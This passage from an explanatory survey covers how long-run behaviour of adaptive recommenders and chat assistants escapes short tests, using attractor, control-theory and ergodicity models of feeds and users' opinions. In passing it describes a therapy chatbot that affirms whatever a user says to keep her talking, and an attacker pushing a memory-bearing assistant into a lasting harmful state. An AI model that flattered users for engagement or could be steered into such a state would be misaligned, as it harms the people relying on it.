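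Pacchiardi and colleagues think something similar is plausible in AI systems that learn from use, because the operations that update memories and parameters are highly non-linear. They cite earlier work that found chaos in very simple learning programs interacting with their surroundings. Adding randomness does not remove the problem, because random systems can also amplify small differences. None of this establishes that any particular assistant or feed is chaotic.

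The other obstacle is that a system may have several attractors. An *attractor* is a set of states towards which trajectories settle from some range of starting points, and that range is its *basin*. Imagine a feed in which the share of crime stories is $x$. Each night, it sets the next day's share to the chance that at least two of three stories drawn at random from the current feed are about crime:

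$x_{t+1} = 3x_t^2 - 2x_t^3$

A feed that starts with 45% crime stories goes to 43%, 39%, 34%, 26% and on towards zero, while one that starts with 55% goes to 57%, 61%, 66%, 74% and on towards 100%. If new accounts always start at 20%, a tester who opens a thousand of them will see crime stories fade away in every one. Her test won't show what happens to a reader who pushed her feed past 50% by following a murder trial for a week.

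Memory could have a similar effect in a chat assistant, because stored memories influence what the assistant retrieves, which can influence what it stores next. Chance events sometimes knock a system out of a shallow attractor. Users can deepen an attractor by rewarding the outputs typical of it. An attacker might push a system into a harmful basin, where it could stay long after the attack ends.

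Both obstacles are easier to detect than to rule out. Two runs that start almost identically and end far apart can reveal sensitivity, and one run that settles somewhere new can reveal another attractor. To rule out sensitivity, testers would have to show that no state is sensitive. To rule out other attractors, they would have to show that no starting point leads to one they have not found. Both claims cover all states, but a sandbox visits only some of them.

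Even positive findings need careful interpretation. As with the matched pairs of accounts, chance alone can make two runs diverge. A run that appears to have settled may also be changing very slowly, because settling means staying settled indefinitely, which a test of fixed length cannot show. For most practical purposes, this hardly matters. If a feed shows a reader only crime stories for two years, any harm to her during that time does not depend on whether the feed would eventually have changed.

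### When short tests are enough

Everything so far assumes that a test starts from a fresh account and that nobody knows much about how the system works. If either assumption is false, a short test can show much more.

The most direct remedy is to start tests from later states. In the example where the risk begins after step 200, testers who can put the system into the state it would reach by then can do 30 runs of 100 steps from there and will miss the harm only 5% of the time. An engineer who knew about the counter in the 787 could set it just below its limit instead of waiting eight months.

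If testers can cover every relevant state, a single step from each may be enough. Let $G$ be a set of acceptable states. If the system starts in $G$, and every possible step from a state in $G$ ends in $G$, the system never leaves $G$, however long it runs. Alpern and Schneider note that proofs of safety properties rest on this kind of *invariance* argument. A liveness proof needs a quantity that keeps falling and cannot fall forever. For instance, a narrow feed might have a queue of 50 crime stories. If it must remove one at every step, cannot add any, and broadens when the queue is empty, it will broaden within 50 steps.

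But the relevant state includes the user's as well as the assistant's. A company can copy an old account or load two years of saved memories into an assistant, but it cannot give a volunteer the experience of having relied on that assistant for two years. It can recruit people who already have long histories, but they may differ from people who stopped using the product, some of whom may have stopped because it harmed them.

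Another remedy is to limit how long the system remembers. If it erases its entire memory every 100 steps, it operates in separate runs of at most 100 steps, and a 100-step test can cover its side of the interaction. Both engineering failures had remedies like this. The FAA required operators to switch off the 787's electrical power periodically. GAO found that rebooting the Patriot every few hours, which took 60 to 90 seconds, would have prevented the large errors. But resetting the app does not erase the reader's memory of last month's burglaries.

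Even if a system has limited memory, an early input can affect its behaviour indefinitely unless the system is fully reset. Suppose an app remembers only the last click and shows another story on the same topic. Its responses are easy to test, since there is one for each topic. But if the reader clicks on whatever appears, each click leads to another story on the same topic, so her first click still determines the topic she sees a year later, long after the app has stopped storing it.

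Knowing something about the probabilities can also help. *Faster Statistical Model Checking for Unbounded Temporal Properties* (Daca, Henzinger and colleagues, 2015) studies systems with a finite number of states, in which the probability of each move depends only on the current state. In its example, half the runs reach a goal and the other half move back and forth between two other states, so the probability of ever reaching the goal appears to be 0.5. But if there is a rare way out of those two states to the goal, every run eventually reaches the goal and the true probability is 1. No finite run can rule out such an exit if its probability may be arbitrarily small.

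But if testers know that every possible move has a probability of at least 0.01, they can stop after about 500 visits to each of the two states. If a state has an exit, the chance of not seeing it in 500 visits is at most $0.99^{500}$, or about 0.7%. Daca and colleagues extend the method to long-run averages and note that minimum rates are usually known for systems such as chemical reactions. Nobody knows such a minimum for the chance that a reader loses interest in crime, and an outside auditor of a feed could not see the states anyway.

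Proving a rate of forgetting would also solve much of the problem. If any two copies of the loop that start in different states move 10% closer together at each step, less than 0.003% of the original gap remains after 100 steps, so a long-run result from one starting state holds for all of them. Nazarov and colleagues use a weaker condition, in which the copies only have to move closer on average, but this must still hold for every pair of states. This approach therefore still needs a claim about all states, but the claim is proved from a description of the system instead of by trying one state after another.

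Developers can design systems to make such proofs easier. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest update rules that make different states converge, and limits that stop a system from accumulating experience beyond the period over which forecasts are reliable. They also suggest "circuit-breakers" that pause or reverse learning when a monitor can no longer predict how the system will change. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes that a deployed system should have to stay within a measurable distance of the version that testers examined, and that evaluators should state how long their results remain valid.

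### Users have finite lives

People use a news app for a limited time, so a guarantee about its behaviour over infinite time may not cover the period that matters. Pacchiardi and colleagues concede that even if a system's long-run statistics do not depend on where it started, this "says nothing about finite-horizon behaviour". Suppose that each day a feed closes 0.01% of the remaining gap between a reader's initial mix of stories and its long-run mix. The effect of the starting point does fade, but half of the gap is still there after 19 years. A girl who joins at 13 would spend her whole adolescence with most of the gap remaining, even if a theorem correctly showed that the feed ends up balanced.

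The same difficulty arises in ordinary software. *From Liveness to Promptness* observes that designers who write "eventually" usually mean "within some limit", and that a system that can take any length of time to do what is required is often unacceptable. A deadline also makes the claim easier to test. Henzinger (1992), in *Sooner Is Safer Than Later*, points out that a requirement for something good to happen within a set time has many characteristics of a safety property. A single narrow spell of 31 days would refute the claim "The feed broadens again within 30 days". Promising only that some limit exists is not enough, because a tester who has waited 31 days cannot rule out a limit of 32.

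Claims with a time limit also need fewer assumptions. Daca and colleagues note that testers can assess such claims statistically even when the system is a complete black box, as long as they can observe enough runs. For example, if a company followed about 300 randomly chosen users for five years and found no case of a particular harm, it could conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of users suffer that harm within five years.

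The objection is therefore right that infinite time is the wrong standard for judging a product. Short tests are still inadequate, because the 300 users have to be followed for five years and most A/B tests end within three months. By the end of the study, the company would probably have replaced the product several times. Simulation can speed up the app's side of those five years, but it uses a model of each user in place of the real person.

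Long-run mathematics is still useful despite this objection. An invariance proof covers every moment, including those in the near future. A proof that the loop's starting point eventually stops mattering can tell us about a human lifetime if it also gives the rate at which this happens, as the example of the 13-year-old shows. Long-run results can also matter for a feed with shared parameters, because the feed can outlast any of its users. Someone who joins after eight years has no history of her own, but eight years of other people's clicks have shaped the parameters that choose her first story.

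## Mathematical models of a recommender and its users in a feedback loop

To prove anything about the long run, researchers need an exact description of both the app and its user. Nobody has such a description of a real person, so they write a simplified one and work out its consequences. Much of this work comes from control theory, the mathematics of feedback in engineered systems such as thermostats and autopilots. One of the earliest such models has a single reader, a single disputed issue and two kinds of story.

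### One reader and two kinds of story

Rossi, Polderman and Frasca (2019), in *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations*, represent the reader's opinion on an issue such as immigration by a number $o$ between −1 (completely against) and +1 (completely in favour). Every story takes a side, so its position $p$ is either −1 or +1. The app shows her one story at each step, and her opinion becomes

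$o(t+1) = \alpha\,o(0) + \beta\,o(t) + \gamma\,p(t)$

The weights $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$, which add up to 1, set how much her new opinion depends on her original opinion, her current opinion and the latest story, respectively. Her original opinion enters at every step, so it keeps pulling her back.

She clicks on the story with probability

$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,o(t)\,p(t)$

A reader with an opinion of 0.30 therefore clicks on 65% of favourable stories and 35% of unfavourable ones. This is a simple form of confirmation bias, the tendency to prefer information that agrees with what one already thinks.

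The app cannot see her opinion. It starts by showing her one story of each kind in random order. From then on, it compares the share of favourable stories she has clicked with the share of unfavourable ones. It shows the kind with the higher share with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and the other kind with probability $\varepsilon$, so it keeps exploring. If the shares are equal, it chooses at random.

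Each story shifts her opinion whether or not she clicks, because she has seen the headline. Her confirmation bias therefore affects her opinion only by changing what the app shows her. If the app ignored her clicks and showed both sides equally often, the bias would not affect her final opinion. Rossi and colleagues chose this assumption so that any lasting slant must come from the feedback loop. They consider it cautious because they expect a reader influenced only by the stories she opens to become even more biased.

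### Two long-run opinions for the same reader

Suppose favourable stories take the lead in clicks and never lose it. The app then shows position +1 with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and position −1 with probability $\varepsilon$, so the average position is $1-2\varepsilon$. Her average opinion settles at the value $o_+$ that the update rule leaves unchanged:

$o_+ = \alpha\,o(0) + \beta\,o_+ + \gamma(1-2\varepsilon)$

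Since $1-\beta = \alpha+\gamma$, this gives

$o_+ = \frac{\alpha\,o(0) + \gamma(1-2\varepsilon)}{\alpha+\gamma}$

If unfavourable stories keep the lead instead, only the sign of the second term changes:

$o_- = \frac{\alpha\,o(0) - \gamma(1-2\varepsilon)}{\alpha+\gamma}$

The gap between her average opinion and its long-run value shrinks by the factor $\beta$ at each step, so $\beta$ affects how fast the average converges but not its long-run value.

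Rossi and colleagues simulate a reader with $\alpha = \gamma = 0.15$, $\beta = 0.70$ and a mildly favourable original opinion of 0.30, using an app with $\varepsilon = 0.05$. With a favourable majority, her long-run opinion is $(0.045 + 0.135)/0.30 = 0.60$, twice as favourable as her original one. With an unfavourable majority, it is $(0.045 - 0.135)/0.30 = -0.30$, which makes her a mild opponent.

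The click rule gives a long-run click-through rate of $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.9 \times 0.60 = 0.77$ in the favourable case and $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.9 \times 0.30 = 0.635$ in the unfavourable one. If the app chooses at random, the average position is zero, her opinion settles at $0.045/0.30 = 0.15$, and she clicks on half of the stories.

| What the app mostly shows | Long-run opinion | Click-through rate |
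|---|---|---|
| Favourable stories | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| Unfavourable stories | −0.30 | 0.635 |
| Both equally (random choice) | 0.15 | 0.50 |

These are averages, and her opinion fluctuates around them. A long series of favourable stories takes it to 0.65, and a single unfavourable one then lowers it to 0.35.

Both personalised outcomes differ from the random one by 0.45, in opposite directions. If equal numbers of such readers reached each outcome, their average opinion would be 0.15, the same as under random recommendations. Experimenters who compared only average opinions would find no effect, although the app had changed every reader's opinion. They would also have to compare the spread of opinions. Clicks would not reveal the problem either, because the click-through rate is well above 0.5 in both cases and the company would count both as successes.

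Not every reader can end up either way. An unfavourable majority can last only if it makes her opinion negative. Otherwise she would still click more often on favourable stories, and they would eventually take the lead. This requires

$o(0) < \frac{\gamma}{\alpha}(1-2\varepsilon)$

which is 0.9 with these numbers. A reader who starts at 0.95 has only one possible ending, while anyone who starts between −0.9 and 0.9 has two.

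### An early majority that reverses

Chance in the first few steps strongly influences which majority forms. With the numbers above, the reader has a 13% probability of clicking on the first unfavourable story and skipping the first favourable one. The app then starts with the unfavourable position ahead, although she is mildly in favour.

Such a lead may not last. Rossi and colleagues show one run with these settings in which unfavourable stories dominate the early phase but favourable ones end up in the majority. A tester who stopped during the early phase would have found the reader's opinion heading for −0.30 and the click-through rate heading for 0.635, and would have concluded that the app turns mild supporters into mild opponents. By the end of the full run, the reader was more supportive than at the start, although nobody had changed the app.

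The reversal is possible because the app collects very little data on the position it rarely shows. In the first 100 steps of an unfavourable majority, it shows only about five favourable stories. Once the reader's opinion is near −0.30, she clicks on each of these with probability 0.35, compared with 0.65 for unfavourable ones. There is about a 5% chance that she clicks on at least four of the five, which would put the favourable share at 80% or more and give favourable stories the lead. The app would then show mostly favourable stories, her opinion would shift the same way within a few steps, and her new clicks would strengthen the lead.

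Reversals become rarer as the record grows. After 1,000 steps she has seen about 50 favourable stories, and the chance that their share exceeds 65% by luck alone is less than one in 10,000.

The app also has a much longer memory than the reader. As long as the majority stays the same, any gap between her average opinion and its long-run value shrinks to less than 3% of its original size after ten steps, but the app gives a click from the first day the same weight as one from yesterday. A tester with access to the click record would learn more about the reader's future from that record than from her current opinion.

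### What the algebra proves and what the simulations add

The formulas for the two long-run opinions and click-through rates hold if one position keeps the lead. Rossi and colleagues do not prove that this eventually happens, and they have no formula for the probability of each ending. They rely on simulation for both. They ran the model 1,000 times for each of 21 original opinions, with one set of runs lasting 5,000 steps, and the results clustered closely around the two predicted values.

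The simulations also covered 116 combinations of the three weights. Readers who started at zero ended up on either side about equally often. For readers who started at 0.33, favourable majorities formed in between half and all of the runs, depending on the weights. The limit on which readers can end up on either side comes from a consistency argument rather than a full proof, but it matched the simulations very well.

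The paper's best-known conclusion, that personalised recommendations typically make opinions more extreme, is also based on simulations. It holds in most runs but not all. For example, the reader who moves from 0.30 to −0.30 changes sides without becoming more extreme.

### More randomness, fewer clicks

A designer can reduce the distortion by raising $\varepsilon$, the probability of showing the less-clicked position. For the same reader, the formulas give:

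| Probability of the less-clicked position | Favourable majority: opinion and click rate | Unfavourable majority: opinion and click rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.60 and 77% | −0.30 and 63.5% |
| 15% | 0.50 and 67.5% | −0.20 and 57% |
| 25% | 0.40 and 60% | −0.10 and 52.5% |
| 40% | 0.25 and 52.5% | cannot last |
| 50% | 0.15 and 50% | same as favourable |

With randomness above 35%, the second ending, in which the app shows mostly unfavourable stories, disappears for this reader because she would remain slightly in favour even while seeing them. The randomness also makes the first ending less extreme.

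For a reader who starts at zero, the distance between her long-run opinion and the random outcome is proportional to $1-2\varepsilon$, but the extra clicks are proportional to $(1-2\varepsilon)^2$. Halving that distance therefore loses three quarters of the extra clicks, so a company that earns money from clicks has a strong reason to keep $\varepsilon$ small.

*Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) finds the same trade-off in a simpler model, where users have no original opinion pulling them back. If the app always shows the extreme nearest to a user's current view, two users who start just above and just below the midpoint drift to opposite extremes. Mixing in random content reduces both polarisation and engagement.

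De Pasquale and colleagues also suggest a remedy that reduces engagement less. The app can rank stories by relevance while guaranteeing each viewpoint a minimum of exposure, instead of choosing opposing stories at random. It might show a reader an opposing article by a columnist she already likes, which she is more likely to open than a random one.

### Many users at once

A model with one reader leaves out friends, shared content and other readers' clicks. *Control Strategies for Recommendation Systems in Social Networks* (Sprenger, De Pasquale and colleagues, 2024) extends the one-reader model to a group whose members also influence one another. Its recommender sends everyone the same item, as a television news channel does, and is designed to keep that item close to the opinions of the whole audience.

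The 1,000 simulations used networks of 20 users. In the networks with the fewest connections, the recommender shifted the average user's opinion by only 0.5% compared with having no recommender, but the largest individual shift was over 90%. Reporting only the average would again have missed the users most affected. The shifts were much smaller in networks with more connections.

In one of their examples, six users hold opinions on a scale from 0 to 1. Five start between 0.59 and 0.83 and change their minds easily. The sixth is a radical whose opinion is fixed at 0 and whom none of the others listens to. The recommender still pulls the other five towards the radical's position. Its objective counts engagement from all six, and because it cannot move the radical, it can only make a single item appeal to everyone by moving the rest. A version that planned 50 steps ahead shifted opinions by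 24.9% more on average than one that simply matched the average opinion at each step. The planning version needs perfect knowledge of how opinions change, which no real platform has.

In *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System* (Davidson and Ye, 2025), the 500 users never talk to one another. They are linked instead through the recommender, which favours content that many of them have recently liked. Users can like an item, dislike it or do neither, and the longer they watch it, the more it changes their opinion. The recommender scores each item for each user by that user's past likes and watch time and by the item's general popularity, then picks high-scoring items more often.

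Davidson and Ye's model shows how much the earlier results depend on having only two kinds of story. When the model offered only the two extremes, the population split and moved towards both ends, while users liked more than 90% of what they saw. When it also included a single neutral item, that item went viral and most opinions gathered around it. When it offered eleven or more positions, users could find something close to their own view and their opinions changed little.

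When the weight on popularity was below one half, users received content that matched their own views and polarisation increased. Above one half, everyone tended to receive the same moderate item and polarisation fell. When the recommender concentrated heavily on what each user had liked before, a mostly neutral population became more extreme, but an already polarised one became slightly less so.

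One run resembles the reversal in the single-reader model. For about 800 steps, the recommender showed a wide mix of positions. Then one mildly favourable item went viral, and the recommender showed it to everybody from then on. By step 1,000 it had over 100,000 more likes than any other item, and most opinions had gathered near it. A test that stopped after 700 steps would have found a varied feed. Other runs with the same settings produced no viral item.

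Davidson and Ye stopped every run at 1,000 steps because earlier trials suggested that the system had largely settled by then. However, one event occurred at step 800, so it is hard to rule out another at step 1,200. They have no formula for when an item goes viral. They also acknowledge two artefacts of their equations: users watch about half of any neutral item whatever they think of it, and at most one item can go viral at a time, except when there are only two positions.

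Even when a recommender does not adapt, the possible long-run outcomes can change at a threshold. *On personal recommendations in social networks* (2026) analyses a network in which the platform broadcasts the same constant recommendation to everyone. When the value of the recommendation is low, the only equilibrium is one in which everybody agrees. As the value rises, the system passes through a *fold bifurcation*, a threshold at which equilibria appear or disappear in pairs. Testers who tried only low values could not tell from their results how many long-run outcomes exist at higher ones.

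### When the objective itself is faulty

Most of the recommenders discussed so far follow simple rules. Engineers can instead express everything they want from a recommender as one formula and calculate the policy that does best on it over an unlimited time. *Pathological Regimes of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (Mariano and Frasca, 2026) examines when this calculation gives a sensible answer.

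The formula rewards engagement, which is high when the recommended position and the user's opinion are strong and on the same side. It penalises extreme opinions, departures from what people would have thought without the recommender, and very strong recommendations. The full version covers many connected users with opinions on several related topics.

The main idea is visible with one user and one topic. Let $x$ be her opinion, with zero as the neutral baseline, and let $u$ be the recommended position. The cost at each moment, which the recommender tries to minimise, is

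$-w_E\,xu + w_P\,x^2 + w_R\,u^2$

Here $w_E$ is the weight on engagement, $w_P$ combines the two penalties on her opinion, and $w_R$ is the penalty on strong recommendations. For a given opinion, the cheapest recommendation is $u = w_E x/(2w_R)$. Substituting it gives a cost of

$\left(w_P - \frac{w_E^2}{4w_R}\right)x^2$

If the expression in brackets is positive, extreme opinions always carry a net penalty. If it is negative, the net penalty falls as the user's opinion becomes more extreme, even though the formula includes a term that penalises extremity.

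The shorter *Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (2026) gives the simplest form of the condition for a network. The bracket must stay positive even with the smallest penalties and the largest engagement weight that apply to any user or topic. This means the penalties on opinions must exceed the square of the engagement weight divided by four times the penalty on strong recommendations. Doubling the engagement weight therefore quadruples the level that the penalties on opinions must exceed. If the condition holds, a best policy exists and keeps opinions stable; otherwise, neither is guaranteed.

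In one of Mariano and Frasca's examples, the cost for one topic is $3x^2 - 4xu + u^2$. The condition fails because $4^2/4 = 4$ is greater than 3. The user's opinion changes at the rate $u - 3x$, so a recommendation of $3x$ keeps it constant. If the recommender shows slightly less, $u = (3-\delta)x$, to a user whose opinion starts at 1, the opinion slowly returns to neutral and the total cost over all time is $-1 + \delta/2$. This is −0.95 for $\delta = 0.1$ and −0.995 for $\delta = 0.01$.

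The total cost falls as the user's opinion returns to neutral more slowly. But if $\delta$ is exactly zero, her opinion stays at 1 forever, the reward and the penalties cancel at every moment, and the total cost is 0, which is worse than with a slow return. Mariano and Frasca prove that no policy reaches −1, so the problem has no solution. An engineer who kept improving the policy would return the user to neutral more and more slowly without ever reaching an optimum.

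In another example, a best policy exists but the loop is unstable. For each of two related topics, the terms of the formula combine into $(u - \eta x)^2$, where $\eta$ is greater than 2. The recommender can keep this cost at zero by always recommending a position $\eta$ times as strong as the user's own, but her opinions then grow without limit.

Real opinions cannot grow without limit, and a real recommender can only show content that exists. Mariano and Frasca also assume that the platform knows the whole network and observes every opinion exactly. The examples are therefore best understood as warnings about objectives that do nothing to stop drift. The condition is useful to testers because an engineer can check it on paper before release, without trying any interaction histories, but the result is only as reliable as the assumed rule for how opinions change.

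### Users who steer the algorithm

The users in these models react to what they see but never plan ahead. Real people sometimes skip a video they would enjoy because they don't want a feed full of similar ones. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models users who limit how far their opinions drift by deciding whether to consume recommended content. It leaves to future work the case where the platform adapts in response.

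*The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) studies the recommender and the user together. For example, a user opens a music app at work because she wants calm music, but she also loves a singer whose songs distract her and keep her listening longer. In the model, she decides deliberately whether to start listening, but impulse determines how long she continues. The app optimises for listening time and infers from her choices what kind of user she is. To get calm music, she has to decline the singer's songs and give up some enjoyment now.

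Let each session with the singer be worth $r_a$ to her and each session of calm music $r_b$, which is larger. She values each future step at a fraction $d$ of the one before it. If she always accepts the singer, she gets a total of $r_a/(1-d)$. If she refuses once and the app switches to calm music from the next step, she gets $d\,r_b/(1-d)$. Refusing is worthwhile when $d\,r_b > r_a$, which is the same as

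$\frac{1}{1-d} > \frac{r_b}{r_b - r_a}$

The left side is her effective planning horizon, roughly how many steps ahead she takes into account. (This is unrelated to the horizon of a test.) If calm music is worth 10 and the singer 8, she must look more than 5 steps ahead to turn the singer down, and if the singer is worth 9.5, more than 20. A user with a shorter horizon keeps accepting the singer, and the app keeps offering more.

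This threshold applies when there are too few users like her to change what the app offers by default. If there are enough, the app offers calm music by default or responds to milder signals, so she does not need to plan as far ahead.

A "not interested" button can shorten the required horizon. Suppose pressing it takes 1 unit of effort, and she would listen to the singer for twice as long as to calm music. Pressing the button shows the app what she wants, so she no longer has to refuse the singer every time and can accept just under half of the offers. The required horizon falls from 5 steps to 3.5.

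Shirali applies the same reasoning to chatbots. A therapy chatbot that affirms whatever a user tells it may keep her talking longer while delaying her progress. Two people who want the same thing from it could have very different experiences if one thinks only about today's conversation and the other about the coming months.

A scripted test user that always accepts what it is programmed to like behaves like a user with a very short planning horizon, so the test's results may not apply to people who deliberately train their feeds. But Shirali's model probably makes steering look too easy, because it assumes that users know what each kind of content is worth to them and that the app already knows how each type of user behaves.

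### How far the assumptions match real users

Rossi and colleagues justified their user model with earlier literature and did not fit it to records of real readers. Davidson and Ye also chose their main settings by judgement. For example, they assumed that users are highly open to influence. When they repeated the simulations with users who were much less open to influence, they found similar patterns but smaller effects.

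The opinion rule, a version of the Friedkin–Johnsen model, has the best support. In this model, people average the opinions around them but stay attached to their original views. Davidson and Ye describe it as one of the few opinion models with extensive empirical backing. However, much of the evidence concerns people who influence one another. Rossi and colleagues cite experiments in which opinions moved closer together after a discussion, and a headline chosen by an app may not have the same effect as a conversation.

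The click rule, which assumes that people click on what they agree with, is weaker. It comes from an earlier theoretical definition of a biased user. De Pasquale and colleagues concede that people also engage with content they find offensive or enraging. If a reader clicks on stories that make her angry, the app will show her more of them. Rossi and colleagues' opinion rule would then move her opinion towards the view that angers her, although in reality she might well become more hostile to it.

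Some assumptions have more direct evidence. Davidson and Ye based their treatment of watch time on an audit by Boeker and Urman, who found that watching at least a quarter of a TikTok video significantly affected later recommendations. Shirali cites work by Haupt and colleagues and by Cen and colleagues as empirical support for the assumption that users act strategically. These findings are better evidence for the direction of an effect than for the exact equation used to model it.

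The size of the effect in the single-reader model depends mainly on the ratio of $\gamma$ to $\alpha$, the weight of the latest story relative to the reader's original opinion. Rossi and colleagues' example sets the two weights equal. If the original opinion counted nine times as much as the latest story, with $\alpha = 0.27$ and $\gamma = 0.03$, the reader who starts at 0.30 would end up near 0.36 under personalisation and 0.27 under random choice, and the unfavourable ending would no longer occur. Whether the app can turn a supporter into an opponent therefore depends on this ratio, which nobody in this line of work has measured on a real feed.

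Researchers could estimate it by repeatedly asking the same readers for their opinions and recording every story the app shows them. They would also learn how much time one step represents, which the model does not specify. Without knowing that, they cannot tell whether the small shift that Gauthier and colleagues found on X is larger or smaller than the model predicts. Researchers could also train a model of the user on recorded behaviour instead of writing its equations by hand, but click records do not include opinions.

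## When long-run outcomes do not depend on the starting point

In the news model with two long-run opinions, a few early clicks can determine which one the reader ends up with. Robert Shorten of Imperial College London, Jakub Mareček of the Czech Technical University and their colleagues study the conditions under which such early accidents have no lasting effect.

Their early work concerned shared resources such as electricity, roads and parking spaces. A company that promises each household a certain average share of the supply must be sure that this share does not depend on its software's starting state. *Iterated Piecewise-Stationary Random Functions* (2019) treats this as a basic requirement for any provider that wants to write contracts. The group later turned to platforms run by AI. In a 2025 lecture, summarised in the Czech Technical University's *Fairness in Repeated Uses of AI Systems*,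 Mareček gave the example of drivers with identical abilities whose earnings diverge.

### Equal treatment and equal impact

*Closed-Loop View of the Regulation of AI* (Zhou, Ghosh and colleagues, 2022) borrows two ideas from American civil-rights law. *Equal treatment* concerns one pass round the loop, in which the system produces an output and the users respond. *Equal impact* concerns the average over infinitely many passes. Equal treatment does not guarantee equal impact. For example, the city of New Haven gave all its firefighters the same promotion test, but the pass rates differed by race. The city declined to use the results, and the dispute reached the US Supreme Court.

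Let $\pi(k)$ be the system's output at step $k$ and $y_i(k)$ the action of user $i$. Equal treatment requires that everyone receives the same $\pi(k)$ and that

$y_i(k) = \bar{r}$ for every user $i$,

where the constant $\bar{r}$ does not depend on the initial conditions. Read literally, this is very strict, because it requires everyone to act identically. Nazarov and colleagues relax it in their later version. They compare only people within a class $C$ who share the attributes that the law does not protect, such as bank customers of similar wealth, and only the expected actions have to match:

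$\mathbb{E}[y_i(k)] = \bar{q}(k)$ for every $i$ in $C$

Equal impact, which came up earlier as an example of a claim about long-run averages, replaces the single action with $A_i(n)$, the average of user $i$'s first $n$ actions. As $n$ grows,

$A_i(n) \to \bar{r}$ for every user $i$ and every starting state

*On the Ergodic Control of Ensembles* (Fioravanti, Mareček and colleagues, 2018) uses *predictability* for the weaker requirement that each user's long-run average does not depend on the starting point, even if the averages differ between users.

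Zhou and colleagues illustrate the conflict with a lender that offers $50,000 to anyone who has never defaulted. The rule is the same for everyone, but a group with lower incomes will default more often on a loan of that size, and the lender will then turn its members away for good. If the lender instead offers three times each applicant's salary, it treats people differently, but the poorer group may be able to repay, build a credit history and eventually do as well as everyone else.

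### A next state drawn from several maps

To find out when averages settle, the group describes the whole loop as an *iterated function system*. This is a list of maps, each of which turns the present state into a next state. At each step, one map is picked at random according to the probabilities assigned to them. *Unique Ergodicity in the Interconnections of Ensembles with Applications to Two-Sided Markets* (2021) notes that such a system can represent any discrete-time Markov chain, meaning any random process whose next step depends only on its present state.

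Suppose the news app offers a crime story every day and adjusts the share of crime in the feed, $x$, according to whether the reader clicks:

- after a click, $x$ becomes $0.9x + 0.1$
- after a skip, $x$ becomes $0.9x$

Suppose also that she clicks on half of all days, whatever her feed looks like. If two accounts start at 80% and 20% crime and receive the same clicks, either map multiplies the gap between them by 0.9. The gap shrinks from 60 percentage points to 54, then 48.6, and so on towards zero. Each account's crime share keeps moving, since each click raises it and each skip lowers it, but its distribution settles into a stationary one centred on 50% with a standard deviation of about 11 points.

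Here every map brings the accounts closer. *Contraction on average* asks for less, namely that two copies started in different states are expected to move closer at each step. Let $g$ be the gap between two states, and let $g_m$ be the gap once map $m$, which chance picks with probability $p_m$, has acted on both. The condition that Nazarov and colleagues use then amounts to

$p_1 g_1 + p_2 g_2 + \dots < C\,g$ for every pair of different states,

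where $C$ is a number below 1. If one map widens every gap by half, another cuts every gap to 40%, and the two are equally likely, the ratio of the new gap to the old one averages 0.95 and the condition holds for any $C$ between 0.95 and 1.

Elton (1987) proved in *An ergodic theorem for iterated maps* that, with maps of this kind, time averages converge to the same constant from any starting point with probability one. Fioravanti and colleagues use a version of the condition that averages the logarithm of the ratio, which more systems satisfy. For example, maps that double the gap half the time and quarter it the other half have an average ratio of 1.125, so they fail the condition above. But a doubling and a quartering together halve the gap, so in a typical long run the gap still shrinks towards zero.

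### From a contraction factor to a test length

If the expected gap shrinks by a factor of $C$ at each step, then after $n$ steps it is $C^n$ of what it was. It falls below 1% once

$n > \frac{\ln 0.01}{\ln C}$

For $C = 0.9$ this takes 44 steps, and for $C = 0.99$ it takes 459. At one step a day, the first test lasts about six weeks and the second about fifteen months.

The factor has to describe the whole loop, including the user. The reader above clicked on half of all days regardless of her feed, so there was no closed loop. A more realistic reader clicks more often when the feed contains more crime, say with probability $0.05 + 0.9x$. Two such readers whose feeds are 60% and 40% crime click with probabilities of 59% and 41%. If the same random number decides both clicks, the readers do the same thing as often as possible. They both click or both skip on 82% of days, and the gap between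 their feeds shrinks from 20 points to 18. On the other 18% of days only the first reader clicks, and the gap widens to 28. The expected gap is 19.8 points, so the factor is 0.99.

If her probability of clicking equals $x$ exactly, the expected gap stays at 20 points. The feed ends up with either all crime or none, and the chance of all crime equals the starting share, so a reader who starts at 20% has a one-in-five chance of an all-crime feed.

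| Probability of a click | Expected gap after one step | Steps until the start counts for less than 1% | Long-run share of crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 90% of the old gap | 44 | Varies around 50% |
| 5% plus 0.9 times the share of crime | 99% | 459 | Varies around 50% |
| Equal to the share of crime | 100% | Never | All or nothing |

The app's two maps are the same in every row, and each shrinks gaps to 90% of their size. A tester who examined only the maps would plan 44 steps for all three readers. The theorems exclude the third case by also requiring that the probability of each map vary smoothly with the state and never fall below some positive minimum. The third reader violates the minimum because her chance of skipping falls towards zero as the feed fills with crime. Fioravanti and colleagues warn that this minimum is a real requirement, not just a convenience for the proof.

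A process with a factor of exactly 1 can still have long-run behaviour that does not depend on its starting point. *An iterated random function with Lipschitz number one* (2025) discusses one that converges to a single stationary distribution, as long as its random steps are not all multiples of some common unit. In such a case, testers cannot use the factor to work out how long a test should run, and would need another argument.

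Even when the starting point stops mattering, a test still needs enough readings to estimate the average. In the second row, the share of crime has a standard deviation of 30 points, and each day's share is close to the previous day's. Measuring the average to within 5 points by following a single account would take about 27,000 days, or 75 years. Testers could instead open about 140 accounts, wait 459 days and take one reading from each. The accounts can start in any state, because after 459 days the starting state hardly matters. Knowing the contraction factor justifies using many accounts in place of one long run.

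### A two-state cycle

Contraction relies on small differences between states, and some systems have none. A bank either approves a loan or refuses it. For systems with finitely many states, Fioravanti and colleagues draw a graph instead, with an arrow from one state to another wherever a single step can lead there. If the arrows provide a route from every state to every other, the graph is *strongly connected*, and the loop has a stationary distribution. (They also assume that every possible response keeps a minimum probability and that the controller forgets its own past.)

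A strongly connected graph does not guarantee convergence. For example, an app might show each user only crime one day and only sport the next, forever. If half the users are on a crime day and half on a sport day, the same is true the next day, so this even split is stationary. But if all users start on a crime day, they all switch together, and the split never becomes even.

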